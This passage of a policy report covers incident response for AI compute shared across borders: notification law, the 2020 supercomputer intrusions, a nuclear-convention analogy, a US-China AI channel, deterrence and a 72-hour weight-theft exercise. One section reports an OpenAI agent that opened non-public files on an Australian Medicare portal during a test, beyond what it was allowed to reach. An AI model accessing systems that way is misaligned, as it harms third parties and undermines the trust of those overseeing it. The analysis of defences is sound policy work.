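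Other laws require companies to share information. NIS2, the European Union's main cyber security directive, requires data centre and cloud providers to send the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. European law can also treat an internet address as personal data. Network security is a legitimate reason to process such data, but a company still needs a legal basis for sending it outside the EU. An operator in Frankfurt could therefore have to report an incident to the German authorities within a day while its lawyers were still deciding whether it could send an internet address involved in that incident to California.

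Secrecy rules cause a different conflict. Suppose an American agency gives a developer a classified warning about an intruder, and the developer then finds the intruder in its foreign data centre. The contract requires the developer to tell the operator within 24 hours, but American law forbids it to reveal the warning. The developer can send what it found in its own records and leave out the warning. The contract should explicitly allow this, so that the operator can't later call the omission a breach.

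Governments could remove many of these conflicts with a short list of information that companies may always send one another. The list might contain server addresses, file fingerprints and the time of an attack, but no names or customer data. Each state would promise not to punish a company for sending or receiving anything on the list, and put that promise into its own law. A host state could make the same promise in its assurance agreement, in return for chips.

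Companies would also save time if one report satisfied several authorities. Under the American reporting law, a company that has reported an incident to another federal agency can be exempt from reporting it to CISA if the two agencies have agreed to share reports. The United States could offer similar terms to a foreign regulator if it trusted the regulator to pass reports on promptly and not hand them to its own country's intelligence service. The first agreements will therefore almost certainly be between close allies, and a developer in the Gulf should plan to file every report separately for some years.

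## Responding together to a theft or an attack

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can act on it. At a shared data centre, the engineer who notices a theft may not have the authority to shut down the machines, and the company that does may not be allowed to send the machines' records abroad. The parties have to agree on these powers in advance, because they won't negotiate them well during an emergency.

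### Seven tasks

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked playbooks for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. A playbook for shared compute would have to cover seven tasks, some of which overlap in time.

| Task | Who has the authority | What to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The operator on its network; the developer for requests to use its weights | Which alarms count as an incident, and which records each company may read |
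| Contain | The operator can disconnect machines; the developer can withhold keys | Who may stop the work without asking, and who pays for a false alarm |
| Preserve evidence | The operator holds the machines, but the host state's police or courts can seize them | Who keeps copies, and whether a copy may leave the country |
| Notify | Each company tells the other and the authorities; governments tell other states | What triggers a notice, the deadline, and who receives it |
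| Attribute | Companies can identify tools and accounts; accusing a state is normally a government's decision | Who sees the evidence, and how to express doubt |
| Respond | The host state can arrest people; the supplier state can impose sanctions or stop chips; companies can close accounts and sue | Which steps need consultation first |
| Learn | Each party controls its own records and staff | Who leads the review, and what they may publish |

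The companies' interests differ most over containment. If stopping a site for a day costs $3 million and would prevent a theft that costs $1 billion, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a real theft exceeds 0.3 per cent. But an operator that would bear all the cost of stopping and only $50 million of the loss would wait until the chance reached 6 per cent. The developer should therefore be able to order the stop, and should pay for it if the alarm turns out to be false.

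Neither company has much power over a thief outside its own systems. In most countries, a developer that broke into the thief's server to delete the stolen copy would itself be committing a crime. In an air or drone attack, the host state's armed forces and fire service take over, and the companies mainly decide where to move the computing work.

### The supercomputer intrusions of 2020

In May 2020, intruders got into academic supercomputers across Europe. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) describes the response he led at the University of Bath. He explains that researchers who need a lot of computing get accounts on as many machines as they can, and many log in with a digital key instead of a password. An intruder who takes over an account on one machine may find keys to others and a list of the machines the account's owner has used. Administrators can't check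 whether users have protected their stored keys.

The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, described the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another", according to Infosecurity Magazine. In effect, poor security at one site endangered every other site that shared its users.

Bath had no incident plan for its supercomputer, Balena. Late on Monday 11 May, the machine's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about problems at the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Three colleagues formed a team on Tuesday afternoon and asked Davenport to take charge. That evening an administrator recommended blocking outgoing connections, and Davenport approved it within three minutes. On Wednesday Davenport found that the university's email system was treating the team's messages as spam. The team took Balena offline that afternoon, about 40 hours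 after the first email.

Warnings passed between sites by chance as much as by plan. A centre in Jülich told the German branch of Cray, the supercomputer manufacturer, which told Cray's British branch, which told Edinburgh. Britain's regional centres kept information to themselves, and Davenport thinks universities without links to those centres were much worse off than Bath. Even within Bath, the senior official responsible for research learned of the incident from a rumour, a week after Davenport's team had formed.

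Sites also differed in how much they reset. Edinburgh replaced all its passwords and keys. The Belgian network VSC had found no sign of an intrusion, but its *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) told users that all its sites would cancel every existing key on the same day and block most foreign connections by default. At Bath, standard practice was to reset all 25,000 university accounts, but students were about to sit their first online exams, so the university made only recent Balena users change their passwords.

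VSC's approach is the best model for shared compute, because cancelling a key at one site doesn't stop an intruder from using it at another. Bath's exception was still reasonable, and it worked because one person had the authority to make it.

Balena returned to service on 22 May. Another affected machine, at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, returned only in September, with restrictions, according to the university's *IT security*.

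The sites never publicly agreed on a motive. EGI's team blamed cryptocurrency mining, but a spokesman for Edinburgh called such reports about its machine incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects mining was a disguise. In June 2026 he wrote that people without access to classified information still didn't know how the hack worked, so the sites cannot be sure they have fixed the weakness.

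*Security in an evolving European HPC Ecosystem* (Pleiter, Varrette and colleagues, 2021) called for European centres to work together more closely on incidents. *Security operations* (Gabriel, 2023) describes a simulated attack two years later, in which 58 centres and four organisations took part. The European and American organisations still had no clear way to hand the case over, and needed daily meetings to stay coordinated. Some cancelled identities also kept working for a while because the systems had issued them passes that hadn't expired. A shared data centre should use passes that expire within minutes, so that a suspended employee doesn't keep access until the next day.

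Gabriel also describes a 2019 attack that disabled some of the tools EGI's response team used to communicate. Together with Bath's spam problem, this is a strong argument for a second channel that doesn't depend on any of the companies' networks.

### How Australia learned of a breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

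OpenAI noticed the breach in August, while reviewing its models for misbehaviour, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened. It sent the notice to a public mailbox for disclosures. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

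A deadline for notifying the government would have shortened only part of this delay, because OpenAI took weeks to detect what its own agent had done and the government didn't detect it at all. An official investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Earlier notification wouldn't have guaranteed a fast response either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays within the Australian government too.

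OpenAI had a fair reason to check its facts, because a false report to a foreign government could cause needless alarm. But it was investigating its own failure, so it had an interest in taking its time, and it alone decided when the facts were clear enough. A better rule would count the reporting deadline from when the company has good reason to suspect a breach, and let it correct the report later. The EU's NIS2 directive takes this approach, requiring an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

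Who receives an incident report matters as much as the deadline for sending it. Each state in a shared project should name an office that answers at any hour and can reach both its police and its cyber agency, so that a developer doesn't have to search a government website for an address. The duty to report should also cover harm that the developer's own models cause, which a contract about stolen weights could easily leave out.

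### The nuclear notification convention

States have already agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force in October. This was far quicker than for the amendment to the nuclear material convention, which called for states to spend money on their own guards and inspections.

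| | Nuclear convention | A version for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Someone has probably copied a model that could cause serious harm in another state |
| First notice | What happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where | Which developer and site, when, and whether the copy would run |
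| Further details | Cause, size and make-up of the release, weather, measurements and protective steps | The model's dangerous abilities, signs of the thief and defensive steps |
| Recipients | States that the release may affect, and the IAEA | Host and supplier states, then others at risk |
| Contacts | A point in each state that is available at all hours | The same |

The convention's record is mixed. Japan stayed in contact with the IAEA during the Fukushima accident in 2011, though critics found the information slow and incomplete. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Later research pointed to a source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the responsible state could argue that it had no duty to report. The convention lets that state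 decide whether the duty applies, even though reporting would embarrass it, and sets no penalty for wrongly staying silent.

This weakness would be worse in a treaty on stolen weights, because countries have no instruments that can detect the copying of a model abroad in the way that Sweden's detected the Chernobyl fallout. The trigger for giving notice should therefore depend as little as possible on judgement. For example, states could list the models that the duty covers and require notice of any unexplained transfer from a site that is larger than the smallest useful copy of a listed model.

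### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China first tried to set up an emergency channel for AI during Joe Biden's presidency. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

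After the September 2026 summit, the United States and China announced an incident channel and a wider dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two closely match, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines "incident".

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's, so the choice of test would greatly affect how often the channel is used. Governments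 can only warn each other about incidents they know of, and Triolo pointed out that both would first need laws requiring their own companies to report them.

In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US and China were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. His wording suggests the channel was not yet fully working, and there is no public sign that either side had used it. As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

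The channel would be most useful for theft of weights when neither government was the thief. If criminals stole a model that could be used to attack banks in both countries, each government would want to know quickly. But if the United States suspected Chinese intelligence, a call would be an accusation and would reveal that the Americans had noticed the theft.

### Should governments threaten retaliation?

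Besides limiting the damage from a theft through notification, governments can try to deter attempts. Gekker and colleagues propose two documents for the national deterrence strategy that their experts ranked first. A detailed, mostly secret policy would guide officials, and a short public declaration would be deliberately less specific. The threatened consequences could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

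The argument for announcing a response in advance starts from who owns the models. An attack on a military base has fairly predictable consequences, but private companies own the most advanced models, and the American government has not clearly committed to defending them. A foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that stealing one carries little risk. If the United States retaliates anyway, it risks escalation without having given a warning that might have prevented the theft. No American office is currently responsible for writing a policy that would give this warning.

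A threat deters a rational thief only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it is greater than the gain. If a stolen model is worth $2 billion to a state, and the victim has a 25 per cent chance of detecting the theft, identifying the thief and acting, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion. Sanctions that large would also hurt the country imposing them, so the thief might not believe the threat. Doubling the chance to 50 per cent halves the necessary penalty. Good records at the data centre can raise that chance by helping the victim detect the theft and identify the thief, so a smaller, more credible threat can be enough.

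The usual objection to a joint response is that it is hard to establish who was responsible. Gekker and colleagues think the American government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but finds it harder to give the public convincing proof. Evidence can also be faked. In a French case that Gabriel describes, investigators found malicious software and a record of a login from an address in China. But nobody had ever used that address on the internet, and the timeline showed that someone had planted the evidence after the incident was reported. Gabriel attributes the deception to an insider. Investigators caught it partly because they could compare the machine's own logs with separate network records, which is another reason for the developer to keep its own records outside the host state.

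Escalation is a more serious concern, because a government that has publicly promised a particular punishment may feel forced to carry it out when a quiet warning would do. Publicly threatening to punish theft is also awkward, because American agencies steal secrets too, and few rivals would accept that model weights are off limits only to them. A threat to punish sabotage that endangers lives would be easier to defend and would probably win more support from allies.

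Gekker and colleagues also worry that declaring AI assets strategic could advertise both their value and their vulnerability. This objection seems weak for the best-known models, whose value rival intelligence services already know. It is stronger for individual sites and suppliers, because a public list of protected places would also show attackers what to target.

A short declaration that covers both theft and sabotage without promising a fixed response seems worth trying, though an intelligence service that expects never to be caught will ignore it. For shared compute, the declaration should state whether it covers American models abroad. The host state would want to be consulted first, since an adversary could retaliate against the site. If the thief is the host's own intelligence service, the supplier state can respond more quietly by withholding the next delivery of chips.

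### The first 72 hours

The following exercise, in which the times are illustrative, tests the agreements together. An American developer serves a model to the public from a site in the Gulf. Late on a Friday evening, a machine there finishes sending 700 gigabytes to a rented server in a third country. The developer's engineers believe that 500 gigabytes is enough for a useful copy of the model.

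| Hour | What should happen | Agreement needed | Where the response stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer sees the transfer and calls the operator | Live access to the operator's network records | Nobody looks at the records until Monday |
| 1 | The operator disconnects the machines and the developer withholds its keys | Power for night staff to stop the site | Night staff wait for managers while the intruder stays connected |
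| 3 | Engineers copy the machines' memory, disks and door records, and send a sealed copy abroad | The host state's standing permission to export evidence | The only copy stays in a state that may be a suspect |
| 5 | The companies alert named officials in both governments | Contacts, and a duty that begins at suspicion | The notice sits in a public mailbox |
| 8 | Police ask the third country to preserve the data on the rented server | A treaty or police network that includes all three states | The request waits for formal legal assistance, which can take months |
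| 12 | Other developers receive the server's address | A sharing body, with a safe harbour | Lawyers hold the warning back |
| 24 | The developer reports whether the copy would run and what it could do | A common scale of harm | Each government guesses, and one overreacts |
| 36 | Host police question a technician, with the developer's investigator present | Terms for a joint investigation | The developer never learns what the technician said |
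| 48 | American intelligence tells the host state whom it suspects | A way to share conclusions without sources | The host hears nothing, or an accusation it cannot check |
| 60 | The governments discuss penalties and future chip deliveries | A duty to consult before sanctions | The supplier state suspends deliveries, and the host's police stop helping |
| 72 | The parties decide whether to restart the site | A test for restarting, and a named person to decide | The site stays idle, or restarts with the intruder still inside |

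The request at hour 8 could go through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members staff contact points around the clock and can ask one another to preserve data quickly. It will probably come too late to recover the weights, because at 100 megabytes per second the thief can copy 700 gigabytes from the rented server in about two hours. The preserved records may still show who downloaded the weights.

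From hour 24, the parties should therefore assume they cannot recover the stolen copy and concentrate on what the thief could do with it. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find the same flaws, and governments can make sure hospitals and power companies fix them before the thief can exploit them.

The parties should run the exercise a second time with the host state's intelligence service as the thief. The alert at hour 5 would then warn the thief, and the host's police would be investigating their own colleagues. The developer needs the right to tell its own government first and delay notice to the host, but Australia's complaint shows why a host would resist this. One possible compromise is to allow a delay of up to 48 hours with approval from a judge in a third country, who would have to be on call seven days a week.

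Someone should start the rehearsal on a Friday night without warning the staff on duty. Gabriel reports that earlier exercises among research centres revealed outdated contact details, slow replies and poor reports. Announcing the rehearsal a week ahead would give everyone time to correct the phone list, which would hide one of these problems.
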